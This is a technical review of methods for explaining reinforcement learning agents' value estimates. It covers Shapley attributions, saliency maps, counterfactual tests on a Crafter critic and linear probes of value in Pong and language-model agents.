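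*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things that can be attributed to features: the agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes. Attributing a prediction shows how each feature changes an estimate of return, while attributing an outcome shows how much return the agent would lose if it had to choose its action without knowing the feature.

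Their example is a car that passes two road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. Each move gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives 10. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the state's value is 8. The second points left and shows 2 miles, and the value is 9. The car visits both states equally often, so the best estimate without knowing the direction or distance is the average, 8.5. Either feature alone is enough to tell the states apart, so at the first sign each receives half of the −0.5 difference between the state's value and the average, or −0.25.

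At the first sign, the outcome attributions for direction and distance are both zero, because turning left leads to a route of equal length. At the second sign, a wrong turn takes the car off the map for a return of −1. The correct turn is worth 9 and a random choice would be worth 4 on average, so direction and distance each receive 2.5, half of the 5-point difference.

The two kinds of attribution differ most in a game of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. An optimal agent always draws, so every state value and every prediction attribution is zero. Yet in one position the agent must block a winning line or lose, and the outcome attributions are highest for the two squares the opponent has taken. Someone who studied only the critic would identify no important features in that position, even if the policy had learned the rules perfectly.

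All of these calculations require an estimate for a state in which some features are unknown. Beechey and colleagues mainly average the estimates of the states the agent visits that share the known features. The alternative is to fill in the unknown features at random, as if they were independent of the known ones. The choice matters a great deal when features always occur together. Suppose a coin and the end wall always appear together, in half of all frames, and a critic outputs 1 when the wall is present and 0 otherwise, ignoring the coin. With the first method, knowing there is a coin implies there is a wall, so each receives 0.25. With the second, the wall receives 0.5 and the coin 0, which describes the critic correctly. But the second method has to query the critic on combinations it has never seen, such as a coin without a wall, and its output there may mean little.

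The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values for n features require an estimate for each of 2ⁿ subsets, or about 69 billion for 36 features. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained networks to predict the Shapley values instead. In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the approximations came close to the exact values. Training also settled reliably in a version with 36 features, but nobody can calculate the exact values to check that result. They also trained the approximation alongside a learning agent. Its errors stayed fairly low with ten updates for each update of the agent, but with only one or two, they rose sharply when the agent improved quickly.

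*ReShap* (2026) applies Shapley values to policies with many features and several actions at once. In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) use attributions from the critic during training to set how strongly each feature influences the policy's updates. If the critic relies on a feature that is only correlated with reward, a method like this could pass the mistake on to the policy.

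### The case against untested saliency maps

Saliency maps highlight influential pixels. Researchers make them by taking gradients, blurring small regions or masking objects. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used such maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

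Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind by changing the state of the game, so that every image was one the game could produce. A well-known claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. Maps of their agent highlighted the tunnel, but the highlighting weakened when they shifted the bricks to one side and strengthened when they shifted them to the other. It also did not reappear in the same form when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle. The agent's response seemed to depend on where the tunnel was.

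Their other tests used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Fixing the score, randomising it or making it count down reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but left the score's salience almost unchanged. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between the salience of enemies and their distance from the player, although enemies had appeared to become more salient as they came closer. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect on their salience.

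The maps may still have described the network accurately. A map that changes when the bricks move could reflect a network that responds to tunnels in only one part of the screen. The error is to conclude that the agent understands tunnels because that region affects the output. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations and experiments to test them.

### What attribution can establish about rules

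Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that part of the problem comes from the methods' mathematics. Their theorem covers any method whose attributions add up to the output minus a baseline and which treats each feature separately when the features do not interact. Such methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values. If the network is flexible enough, these attributions are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

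A feature can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would lower the estimate. Suppose a critic's estimate depends only on the agent's health. The estimate is 0.2 at zero health, peaks at 0.9 when health is 7, and drops to 0.7 when health is 9. With zero health as the baseline, the attribution to health at 9 must be 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5, because there is no other feature to share the difference. But the estimate is falling at that point, so a little more health would lower it. The attribution measures the total change from the baseline, not the effect of a small change from the current state.

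The theorem covers the worst case, and real networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing there too. Plain gradients did better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images. They conclude that once an analyst has a specific question, changing the input and running the network many times can work better than attribution. Attribution can still find features that matter, as it did in CoinRun, but the edits were needed to confirm that those features mattered.

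Attribution has a more basic limitation when testing for rules. The critic that computes d × p has learned that a diamond is worth something only with a pickaxe. Another critic might compute 0.5d + 0.5p, which gives half the value for either object alone. When both objects are present, integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each in both critics. These attributions are exact, but they don't show whether a critic has learned the rule or has only linked each object with reward.

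Attribution is still a good way to decide what to test. A 64-by-64-pixel image has 4,096 positions an analyst could alter, and an attribution map can narrow them to a few objects. In the diamond example, the analyst could then remove the pickaxe feature from the hidden layer and recalculate the attributions. The diamond's share would fall to 0 in the first critic and stay at 0.5 in the second.

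## Changing one feature at a time to test knowledge of the rules

Suppose an attribution map shows that a critic's estimate depends on a diamond and a pickaxe. To test whether the critic has learned that the diamond can be collected only with the pickaxe, an analyst can delete the pickaxe from the observation, leave everything else unchanged, and run the critic again. Naderi and colleagues used this kind of change, called a counterfactual intervention, to test a Crafter agent's critic on several rules of the game. They describe how they chose and altered the states in enough detail for readers to judge each result.

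### The game, the agent and the test episodes

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a game in which every episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees only the nearest 9 by 7 cells, its inventory, and its levels of health, food, water and energy. Food, water and energy fall over time, and the player starts to lose health when any of them reaches zero. An episode ends when health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

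Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which comes late in the game. The player needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone and coal, a stone pickaxe to collect iron, and a nearby table and furnace to make the iron pickaxe. Each of the 22 achievements earns its reward only once per episode. The game is hard for people too. Hafner recorded 100 games by five experts, who collected a diamond in 12 percent of them and harvested a plant in 8 percent.

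Naderi and colleagues trained their PPO agent in Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). The agent receives a list of 1,345 numbers instead of an image. The list describes the contents of each visible cell, the inventory and the player's condition, so an analyst can change one object exactly. It does not record which achievements the agent has already completed.

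The training run lasted 100 billion steps, but the tests use the checkpoint at 10 billion, around when the gains from further training began to shrink. Naderi and colleagues froze the networks and recorded 10,000 new episodes, with a median length of 632 steps. The agent completed most achievements in nearly every episode, but it collected a diamond in only 35.0 percent of episodes and ate a ripe plant in about a fifth. Matthews and colleagues found the same two weak points in a PPO agent with memory after 1 billion steps, so a lack of memory is probably not the only cause.

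### From a rule to a success rate

The procedure turns a rule of the game into a percentage:

1. Select states in which the rule matters.
2. Make altered copies of each state that differ only in the features under test.
3. Use the rules of the game to rank the copies by value. This ranking is the expected ordering.
4. Run the frozen critic on every copy.
5. Count the states in which the critic's estimates match the expected ordering, and divide by the number of states tested.

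As written, the algorithm requires the critic to rank all the copies correctly. The diamond and iron tests are easier because the critic only has to give one particular copy a higher estimate than the other three, whose order doesn't matter.

For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues took the state immediately before the agent collected its first diamond, from each of the 3,504 episodes in which it did so. The agent was awake, facing the diamond and carrying an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each state by keeping or removing the pickaxe and keeping or removing the diamond. To remove the diamond, they replaced every visible diamond with stone. If the first subscript stands for the diamond and the second for the pickaxe, the expected ordering is:

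V₁₁ > max(V₁₀, V₀₁, V₀₀)

They excluded 21 states in which the agent also carried wood, stone, coal and iron, because it might make a new pickaxe straight away. The critic's input does not show that the agent has already received the reward for making one, so the critic values a state without the pickaxe as if that reward were still available. If the agent could make a pickaxe in 5 steps and mine the diamond in 10, the two rewards would be worth 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ = 1.86. Mining the diamond at once would be worth about 1, so an accurate critic would fail the test.

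In the remaining 3,483 states, the critic satisfied the ordering 3,330 times, or 95.61 percent.

The iron test has the same design, with a stone pickaxe in place of the iron one. Here the exclusion removed 3,281 states, a third of the total, because agents at this stage often carry the wood and stone needed for another pickaxe. The critic passed in 5,757 of the other 6,567 states, or 87.67 percent. Some of the failures may be correct. Wood and stone are common, so an agent without a stone pickaxe may be only a few steps from making one. (The paper's conclusion lists coal, not iron, as the resource that needs a stone pickaxe. This is presumably a slip, since coal needs only a wood one.)

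For the plant test, Naderi and colleagues took the state just before the agent first ate a ripe plant in each of 1,883 episodes and changed a single cell, replacing the ripe plant with an unripe one that the agent can't eat yet. The estimate was higher for the ripe plant in 1,870 states, or 99.31 percent, and the average difference was 0.652. An unripe plant still has some value because it may ripen later. If the ripe plant adds 1 to the estimate, the unripe one adds about 0.35, which would be correct if the agent were certain to eat it about 105 steps later.

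### Water and food

Water should raise the estimate by more when the agent is thirsty, and by more still when it is also close to death. To test this, Naderi and colleagues chose states five steps before the agent drank, with water in view. They set health to 2 or 9 and the water level to 0 or 9, and either kept the visible water or replaced it with grass, which gives eight versions of each state. The effect of seeing water at health h and water level r is:

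Δ(h, r) = V(h, r, water in view) − V(h, r, no water in view)

In the expected ordering, Δ(2, 0) is positive and larger than Δ(2, 9), Δ(9, 0) and Δ(9, 9). The food test is the same, except that it removes visible cows and changes the food level.

| Condition | Water (9,473 states) | Food (9,692 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Full expected ordering | 82.25% | 83.24% |
| Δ(2, 0) is positive | 94.46% | 99.49% |
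| Effect is larger when the level is 0 than when it is 9, at health 2 | 98.47% | 99.82% |
| Effect is larger at health 2 than at health 9, when the level is 0 | 85.63% | 83.53% |

The critic nearly always gave water more value when the agent was thirsty. Most failures came from the comparison between low and high health, where the expected ordering is less certain. An agent that dies loses all its future rewards, so water should matter more at low health early in an episode. Late in an episode, when few rewards may remain, an agent with 2 health points can lose only another 0.2 in reward, while one with 9 can lose 0.9, so the correct ordering might be reversed.

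### Reading progress from the inventory

Naderi and colleagues plotted the critic's estimates over an episode and found that they started high, fell quickly and then stayed close to zero. In their example, the agent completed nearly every achievement by step 300 and collected a diamond at about step 610, when the estimate briefly rose. Estimates should fall as the one-time rewards run out, but this critic has no memory and no list of completed achievements. Naderi and colleagues suspected it was using the inventory to judge how far the episode had progressed.

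They first added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe to an empty inventory, one after another, and the estimate generally fell. For a larger test, they took two observations from each of the 10,000 episodes, at 20 and 80 percent of the way through, and swapped their inventories, changing only the 12 inventory entries. In 8,906 episodes (89.06 percent), the late inventory produced a lower estimate than the early one in both observations. Excluding the 100 episodes in which the two inventories were identical raises the figure to 89.96 percent.

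The inventory is therefore a proxy for something the critic can't observe. It is a very good proxy for tools, which stay in the inventory, so an agent holding an iron sword must already have received the reward for making one. It is less reliable for other achievements, because eating a cow or defeating a zombie leaves nothing in the inventory, and the agent uses up the wood it collects.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned that the world contains a finite amount of reward. The swap shows that the critic uses the inventory, but a critic that had only linked full inventories with low returns would pass the same test. Changing one inventory entry at a time could distinguish the two explanations. If the critic knows the rules, adding a first stone sword should lower its estimate noticeably, because the reward for making one is no longer available. Adding a sixth piece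 of wood to five should change the estimate little, because only the first piece earns a reward.

Discounting is another, simpler explanation for the estimates near zero. With γ = 0.99, a reward 310 steps away is worth 0.99³¹⁰ ≈ 0.04. Even a critic that predicted with certainty at step 300 that the agent would collect a diamond at step 610 should therefore have added only 0.04 to its estimate. Naderi and colleagues warn that the inventory can dominate and distort the critic's estimates, and that a similar shortcut could be dangerous in an agent with more serious responsibilities. Showing that the Crafter estimates are distorted would require comparing them with actual returns.

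### Why most episodes end in lava

The agent ended 69.0 percent of the test episodes by walking into lava. It did so in 78.0 percent of the episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2 percent of the others. Some of these deaths could be accidents, but the rewards also give the agent an incentive to end an episode early.

In Craftax-Classic, entering lava ends the episode without a negative reward. The agent receives −0.1 for each point of health it loses and 0.1 for each point it regains. An agent that has full health and has completed every achievement can get more positive reward only by losing health and then regaining it. If it loses a point now and regains it 26 steps later, the discounted total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁶ = −0.023. Discounting makes every such loss and recovery negative overall, so ending the episode with a reward of 0 is better than continuing.

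The same reasoning can apply when a diamond remains. If the diamond is more than 229 steps away, discounting reduces its value to less than 0.1, even if the agent is certain to collect it. That is too little to compensate for losing one health point now.

This incentive depends on a detail of the rewrite. In the original game's source code (Hafner, 2021), entering lava sets the player's health to 0 and the usual penalty for lost health applies, which is 0.9 from full health. Matthews and colleagues describe differences between the two games in creatures and world generation, but do not mention this one. The table compares lava with starvation for an agent with full health, no food and no other rewards to collect. It assumes that the agent loses one health point every 16 steps, as in the original game.

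| Reward rules | Enter lava now | Starve |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 0 | −0.44 |
| Original Crafter | −0.9 | −0.44 |
| Craftax-Classic with a penalty of 2 for dying | −2 | −0.91 |

Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with the penalty in the last row. It stopped ending episodes in lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants much more often. This supports the explanation based on incentives, although a penalty would also teach an agent to avoid lava accidents. However, the second agent's learning rate fell to zero over 10 billion steps, while the first agent's was still at 90 percent of its starting value at that point. If the comparison used the 10-billion-step checkpoint, some of the gain could come from this difference. In the full version of Craftax, Matthews and colleagues saw rewards rise faster near the end of training and attributed this to the learning-rate schedule.

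Just before the agent entered lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84 percent of cases. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2 percent, and health was full in 57.2 percent. These figures fit the explanation, but they need to be compared with figures from late in episodes when the agent is not about to enter lava, because many of those states may also have low supplies and estimates slightly below zero.

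The negative estimates could have contributed to this behaviour only during training. If the critic estimated −0.05 and the agent entered lava for a return of 0, the advantage was +0.05, which made that action more likely.

Naderi and colleagues call states with negative estimates "depressed states" and compare the lava deaths with self-destructive behaviour in successful people. They draw on Viktor Frankl's account of survival in a concentration camp to argue that agents need a deeper meaning than external reward, but their own remedy was a change to the external reward. Their experiments measured estimates, supplies and deaths, none of which is evidence of anything like human depression.

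### What the success rates rule out

A critic that produced random estimates would pass the diamond and iron tests about 25 percent of the time, since any of the four versions could come first. It would pass the plant test 50 percent of the time. In the water and food tests, a particular one of four effects must be both the largest and positive, which would happen by chance in about 23 percent of states.

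| Test | Success rate | Random estimates | Can a critic that only adds up features pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | 95.61% | 25% | Yes |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | 87.67% | 25% | Yes |
| Ripe plant | 99.31% | 50% | Yes |
| Water | 82.25% | About 23% | No |
| Food | 83.24% | About 23% | No |
| Inventory swap | 89.06% | 25–50% | Yes |

The range for the inventory swap depends on whether the two comparisons are independent. If an inventory shifts the estimate in the same direction in all surroundings, a critic with random preferences would pass half the time.

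All the results are well above chance, but the last column shows why this is not enough. An additive critic gives each feature a fixed value and adds them up. Suppose it adds 0.5 for a diamond and 0.1 for an iron pickaxe. Its estimate is highest when both are present, and it passes the diamond test in every state. But it values the diamond just as much without the pickaxe, so it has not learned the rule.

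If the pickaxe instead has a value of −0.1, the additive critic fails, because removing the pickaxe raises the estimate. The table compares both critics with a third that follows the rule. The third critic's values assume that the only rewards left are for making a pickaxe and mining a diamond. Without a pickaxe, the chance to make one later is worth 0.3, and a visible diamond adds another 0.3. With a pickaxe, the diamond is worth 1.

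| Critic | V₀₀ (neither) | V₀₁ (pickaxe only) | V₁₀ (diamond only) | V₁₁ (both) | Passes? | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | 0 |
| Adds 0.5 and −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No | 0 |
| Follows the rule | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | Yes | 0.7 |

The last column is the interaction contrast:

V₁₁ − V₁₀ − V₀₁ + V₀₀ = (V₁₁ − V₀₁) − (V₁₀ − V₀₀)

The first bracket on the right is the effect of the diamond when the agent has the pickaxe, and the second is its effect when the agent doesn't. The contrast is the difference between these two effects. For an additive critic, the contrast is always zero, whatever values the critic gives to the two features.

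The diamond test already produces the four estimates needed to calculate the contrast. The contrast is probably positive in most states. An iron pickaxe is a sign that the reward for making it has gone, so it should lower the estimate when no diamond is in view, as the simpler tools generally did. In every state that passes the test, the pickaxe raises the estimate when a diamond is present, so the contrast must be positive if the pickaxe lowers the estimate when the diamond is absent. Naderi and colleagues similarly note that the diamond and pickaxe together must offset the reduction caused by an extra item. But the inventory swap changed all 12 entries at once, so it doesn't show the effect of the iron pickaxe alone.

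The contrast could also help where the expected ordering fails. Naderi and colleagues report that the critic's estimate is typically lower for stone with a wood pickaxe than for stone without one, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. They attribute this to the abundance of stone and the strong influence of the inventory. Suppose the pickaxe lowers the estimate by 0.6 when there is no stone and by 0.5 when there is. The critic would fail the ordering test, but the contrast would be +0.1, meaning that stone's effect on the estimate is 0.1 higher when the agent can mine it.

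The water and food tests contain a contrast of this kind. Comparing Δ(2, 0) with Δ(2, 9) tests whether water matters more to a thirsty agent, and the two would be equal for an additive critic. The success rates of 98.47 and 99.82 percent on this comparison are therefore the study's clearest evidence that the critic responds to combinations of features. The plant test has a similar success rate but is much weaker evidence about rules, because a critic could pass it by linking the appearance of ripe fruit with reward.

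A positive contrast could have a cause other than knowledge of the rules. If a critic compresses all low estimates towards zero, any two features that raise the estimate will seem to reinforce each other. A useful control is to repeat the diamond test with an iron sword in place of the pickaxe. Agents make both at a similar stage, from the same materials, but a sword can't mine a diamond. If the contrast is just as large with the sword, the critic is probably responding to a late-game inventory.

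A success rate also treats a difference of 0.001 as equal to a difference of 1. Naderi and colleagues checked that requiring a margin above 0.00001 did not change the diamond result, but a margin that small excludes little more than ties. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* shows why larger margins matter.

In that 2026 paper, the researchers tried several candidate actions in copies of an environment and compared the critic's estimates for the resulting states with how often the agent went on to succeed. The critic correctly ordered only 57 percent of the 195 pairs of states with different estimates. The median difference between estimates was 0.008. Accuracy was 53 percent in the half of the pairs with the smaller differences and 71 percent in the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, the agent succeeded in all three continuations from one state and in none from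 the other, and the critic ordered 11 of these pairs correctly.

### How the choice of states affects the result

In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the agent was one action away from the reward. The critic was trained on many such moments, each followed immediately by a reward of 1. It could pass the diamond test by recognising the combination of a diamond directly ahead and a pickaxe in the inventory, without representing how to reach a diamond or what mining does. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the diamond test covers only diamonds the agent can collect immediately, in episodes where it succeeded.

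These three tests share another weakness, which is that the version that should have the highest value is always the original state, and the others are all edited. If unfamiliar edits tend to lower the critic's estimate, the success rate will rise even if the critic has not learned the rule. An analyst can check this by editing in the other direction, for example by adding an iron pickaxe to real states in which the agent faces a diamond without one. If this edit raises the estimate, unfamiliarity is not the explanation.

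Some edits also create scenes that the game would rarely or never produce. For example, replacing water with grass can leave a meadow with a sandy shore. Replacing a diamond with stone avoids an obvious gap in the rock, but Naderi and colleagues point out that stone is not neutral, because the agent can mine it. The edit also replaces every visible diamond, which sometimes includes more than the one the agent is facing. Repeating the test with a different replacement, such as an open path, would show how much the result depends on the choice of stone.

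An edit can also conflict with information the critic doesn't receive. When Naderi and colleagues removed the iron pickaxe, they left the game's record of completed achievements unchanged, so an agent that played on from that state would earn no reward for making another. The critic doesn't receive this record, and in nearly all its training experience, an agent without an iron pickaxe had not yet earned that reward. Its estimate would therefore look too high when compared with returns from the edited state. Clearing the achievement from the record would make the comparison fair.

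Finally, all the tests were done on one training run. The 95 percent confidence interval for the diamond result, 94.92 to 96.27 percent, shows how much the figure might vary with a different sample of episodes, but not with another network trained from different random weights. The iron and diamond results also come from different sets of states, as Naderi and colleagues note, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the critic has learned one rule better than the other. They also found, again in a single run, that success rates on these tests rose as the agent learned to collect each item.

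### A checklist for designing a test

- Write down the rule, the expected ordering and the size of difference that would count as a success before running the critic.
- Check the ordering against actual returns in a sample of the edited states, with the policy that the critic was trained to evaluate. The rules alone may give the wrong order if the agent can quickly replace a missing tool.
- List what the critic can't observe, and make the hidden state of the simulator agree with each edit.
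- For a rule that involves two features, test all four combinations and report the interaction contrast as well as the success rate.
- Work out how often random estimates would pass, and whether an additive critic could pass.
- Include a control feature that appears at the same stage of the game but has no role in the rule.
- Add features to some states and remove them from others, so that the original state is not always the expected winner.
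- Include states at different distances from the reward and from episodes in which the agent failed.
- Try at least two replacements for every object removed.
- Report the distribution of differences in units of reward, and examine the failures individually.
- Repeat the test on several independently trained agents, and give the variation between agents separately from the variation between episodes.

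## Reading value from hidden activations and testing whether the agent uses it

The Crafter tests were possible because the agent had a critic whose output an analyst could record. Many agents have no critic. For example, a language model that shops or navigates picks its actions by generating text, and developers often train such models without one. Even in PPO, the critic may not explain what the policy does, as with the CoinRun agent that ran through the end wall. The policy may also contain its own value estimate. In these cases, an analyst has to look for a value estimate in the hidden activations.

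The search can support three different conclusions:

- Value can be decoded. A predictor trained on the activations accurately estimates the value of new states.
- Value is represented. The network itself has combined the relevant facts into a value, and the predictor only reads it out.
- Value drives action. If the represented value of an action rises and nothing else changes, the agent becomes more likely to take that action.

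In the toy diamond problem, decoding can succeed even if the network represents no values. Suppose one hidden unit is 1 when the agent is equipped with a pickaxe and 0 otherwise. The predictor 0.72 + 0.08 × (that unit) gives the correct value in both states, but the unit only records whether the agent has the pickaxe. The numbers 0.72 and 0.08 come from the analyst's training data.

### Fitting a linear probe

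The usual predictor is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

V̂(s) = w · h(s) + b

Here h(s) is the list of activations in one layer, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The analyst runs the frozen agent, saves the activations and a target value at each step, and finds the w and b that minimise the squared error. A penalty on large weights helps when the layer has thousands of units.

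What a successful probe shows depends on the target it predicts. Predicting the average return over many continuations tests whether the activations encode the true value under the agent's policy. Predicting the critic's output tests whether the policy network contains the same information as the critic, including the critic's mistakes. A quantity derived from the environment's rules, such as the number of steps to a goal, may differ greatly from the agent's value if the agent often gets lost, but predicting it can show what the network has computed about the environment.

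The activations may also contain clues to the outcome of the episode they come from. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, using language models that answer questions for a reward of 0 or 1. They sampled several answers to each question and set the target for each answer to the average reward of the others. If four answers earn 1, 0, 1 and 1, the target is 0.67 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The linear probe read activations from the question and the reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty. On new questions, it was about as accurate as, and often more accurate than, a separate critic the size of the language model, although the critic did not have the reasoning or the uncertainty measures. The probe estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, not whether a particular line of reasoning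 is going well.

Neighbouring steps of an episode have similar activations and similar values. If the analyst assigns steps to the training and test sets at random, most test states have a near copy in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorizing. Each episode should therefore go entirely into one set, and if the agent plays a map more than once, all episodes on that map should go into the same set.

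A probe can also appear to read value when it is reading elapsed time, because value often rises or falls gradually over an episode, as does any hidden unit that tracks time. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that even weak correlations over time can make neurons appear to encode action values when they do not. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* describes a check that compares neural activity with behaviour from other sessions. For an artificial agent, the analyst could pair the activations from one episode with the values from another. If the probe fits these mismatched pairs equally well, it is probably reading elapsed time rather than value.

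The analyst fits a separate probe to each layer, chooses a layer using validation data, and reports that layer's score on a third set of episodes. If the estimates improve from early layers to late ones, the network is probably doing some of the computation needed to estimate value. Comparing checkpoints instead of layers, as researchers did with the chess program AlphaZero, shows when during training a quantity becomes readable.

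### Could the probe be doing the calculation?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains a probe to predict the labels. The language model can't have computed these labels, so any success must come from the probe's capacity to memorise. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and scored 71.2 percent on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the language model.

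For numerical targets such as value, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times and measures how much lower the error is for a probe trained on the real targets than the average for probes trained on the shuffled ones. If the real probe's error is 0.1 and the shuffled average is 0.4, the reduction is 75 percent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter version that shuffles only among states at the same point in a sequence. In a game, shuffling values among states at the same time step would show whether the probe detects anything beyond the time step.

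Shuffling does not show whether the raw observation would have been enough to predict value, so the analyst can also fit the same probe to the observation and to the activations of an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy can be harder to beat than the raw observation, because even random layers mix their inputs nonlinearly. A simple predictor, such as distance to the goal, is another useful comparison.

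Varying the size of the probe also helps test whether the probe is working out the answer itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict a language model's next moves in a grid. After the model had reasoned, a one-layer probe predicted the next move with 50.6 percent accuracy and a two-layer probe with 66.5 percent, but a four-layer probe did no better than the two-layer one. If the probe were solving the maze itself, one would expect the largest probe to do best. The gain from the second layer could still come from calculation in the probe.

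The interaction contrast from the Crafter tests offers a more specific check. For a linear probe, the contrast in the decoded values is:

w · (h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀)

If the layer stores the diamond and the pickaxe as separate facts, each adding its own fixed pattern of activity, the expression in brackets is zero, so no choice of probe weights can make the decoded value of the diamond depend on the pickaxe. A nonzero contrast means the network combined the two facts before the probe read them. An untrained network may also combine them, so the trained network's contrast should be larger and have the sign the rules require.

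### Looking for value in Pong agents

In 2024, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues searched for value inside PPO agents that had learned Pong by playing one another. They mostly studied an agent with separate networks for the policy and the critic. They trained their supervised probes to predict the critic's output.

They also tried an unsupervised method that needs no target values. Pong is a zero-sum game, so a position worth 0.6 to one player should be worth −0.6 to the other. They recorded each moment from both players' points of view, s and s′, and trained a probe f to minimise:

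(f(s) + f(s′))² + α [ (1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)² ]

The first part is zero when the two outputs are opposites. The part in square brackets pushes the outputs towards 1 and −1, because otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by always outputting 0.

This method had some success in the late layers of the critic. In early layers and in the policy network, it mostly found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. The loss function helps explain this, because the loss is zero for a probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side. In a nearly even position, a probe that correctly outputs 0.1 and −0.1 has a loss of 1.62α, which is higher for any positive α. Dumas and colleagues found that changing α helped little.

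They reported finding value in the policy network with supervised probes, but did not measure how closely any probe matched the critic's output or the actual returns, so the experiment does not establish that value can be decoded from the policy. The critic's estimate was also a poor target because it stayed near even until the ball had passed the paddle. A probe could match much of it just by detecting a ball behind the paddle. One reader suggested testing the probes on artificial states in which the paddle misses the ball by an increasing distance.

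### When the policy ignores a value that a probe can read

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for language-model agents in *Represented but Not Used*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments, without training the models further.

In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5×5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt lists every cell it has seen so far. Over 1,400 maps, the models succeeded in 12.6, 58.1 and 54.6 percent of episodes respectively. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits an instruction, and it earns a reward between 0 and 1. Average rewards over 1,502 tasks were 0.509, 0.293 and 0.250. The agents often alternated between two actions, and the smaller Qwen model did so in 81.2 percent of its Grid episodes.

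Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move in Grid as minus the length of the shortest path from the next cell to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. This value measures distance rather than the expected return under the agent's policy. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product as the average final reward over 40 continuations under the agent's own policy. They left out searches because the agent can type any query.

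The Grid probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted the values of all four moves. Luo and colleagues used 1,200 maps for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The WebShop probe compared the activations at two products' identifiers and predicted which product had the higher value. Both probes used activations from before the model generated any reasoning or action. The baselines were Manhattan distance, which counts steps to the goal but ignores obstacles, and TF-IDF, which ranks products by how closely their wording matches the instruction.

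The next table shows how often the probe and the policy chose the better action.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only policy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
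| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. In WebShop, the probe and the policy were both right or both wrong in only 48 to 51 percent of states, about as often as two coin tosses would agree. The decoded value is therefore almost useless for predicting which product the model will choose.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a similar gap between what a model writes and what it chooses. The language model Gemma2 27B repeatedly calculated a score for each of several options with unknown payoffs, then chose one. Its written calculations pointed to the correct option 89 percent of the time, but it did not reliably choose that option.

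The table shows that value can be decoded from the models' activations, but it is less certain that the models represent it, because the Grid prompt includes the agent's position, the goal and which neighbouring cells are blocked. A probe could rank many moves correctly by adding "the goal is to the right" to "the cell on the right is free". The detour results are better evidence. Luo and colleagues trained another linear probe to predict the distance to the goal from every cell, and it was much more accurate than Manhattan distance where known obstacles forced a detour. The network had probably at least partly combined the obstacles with the goal. Fitting the same probe to the facts in the prompt, and to an untrained network, would show how much the trained network had combined them.

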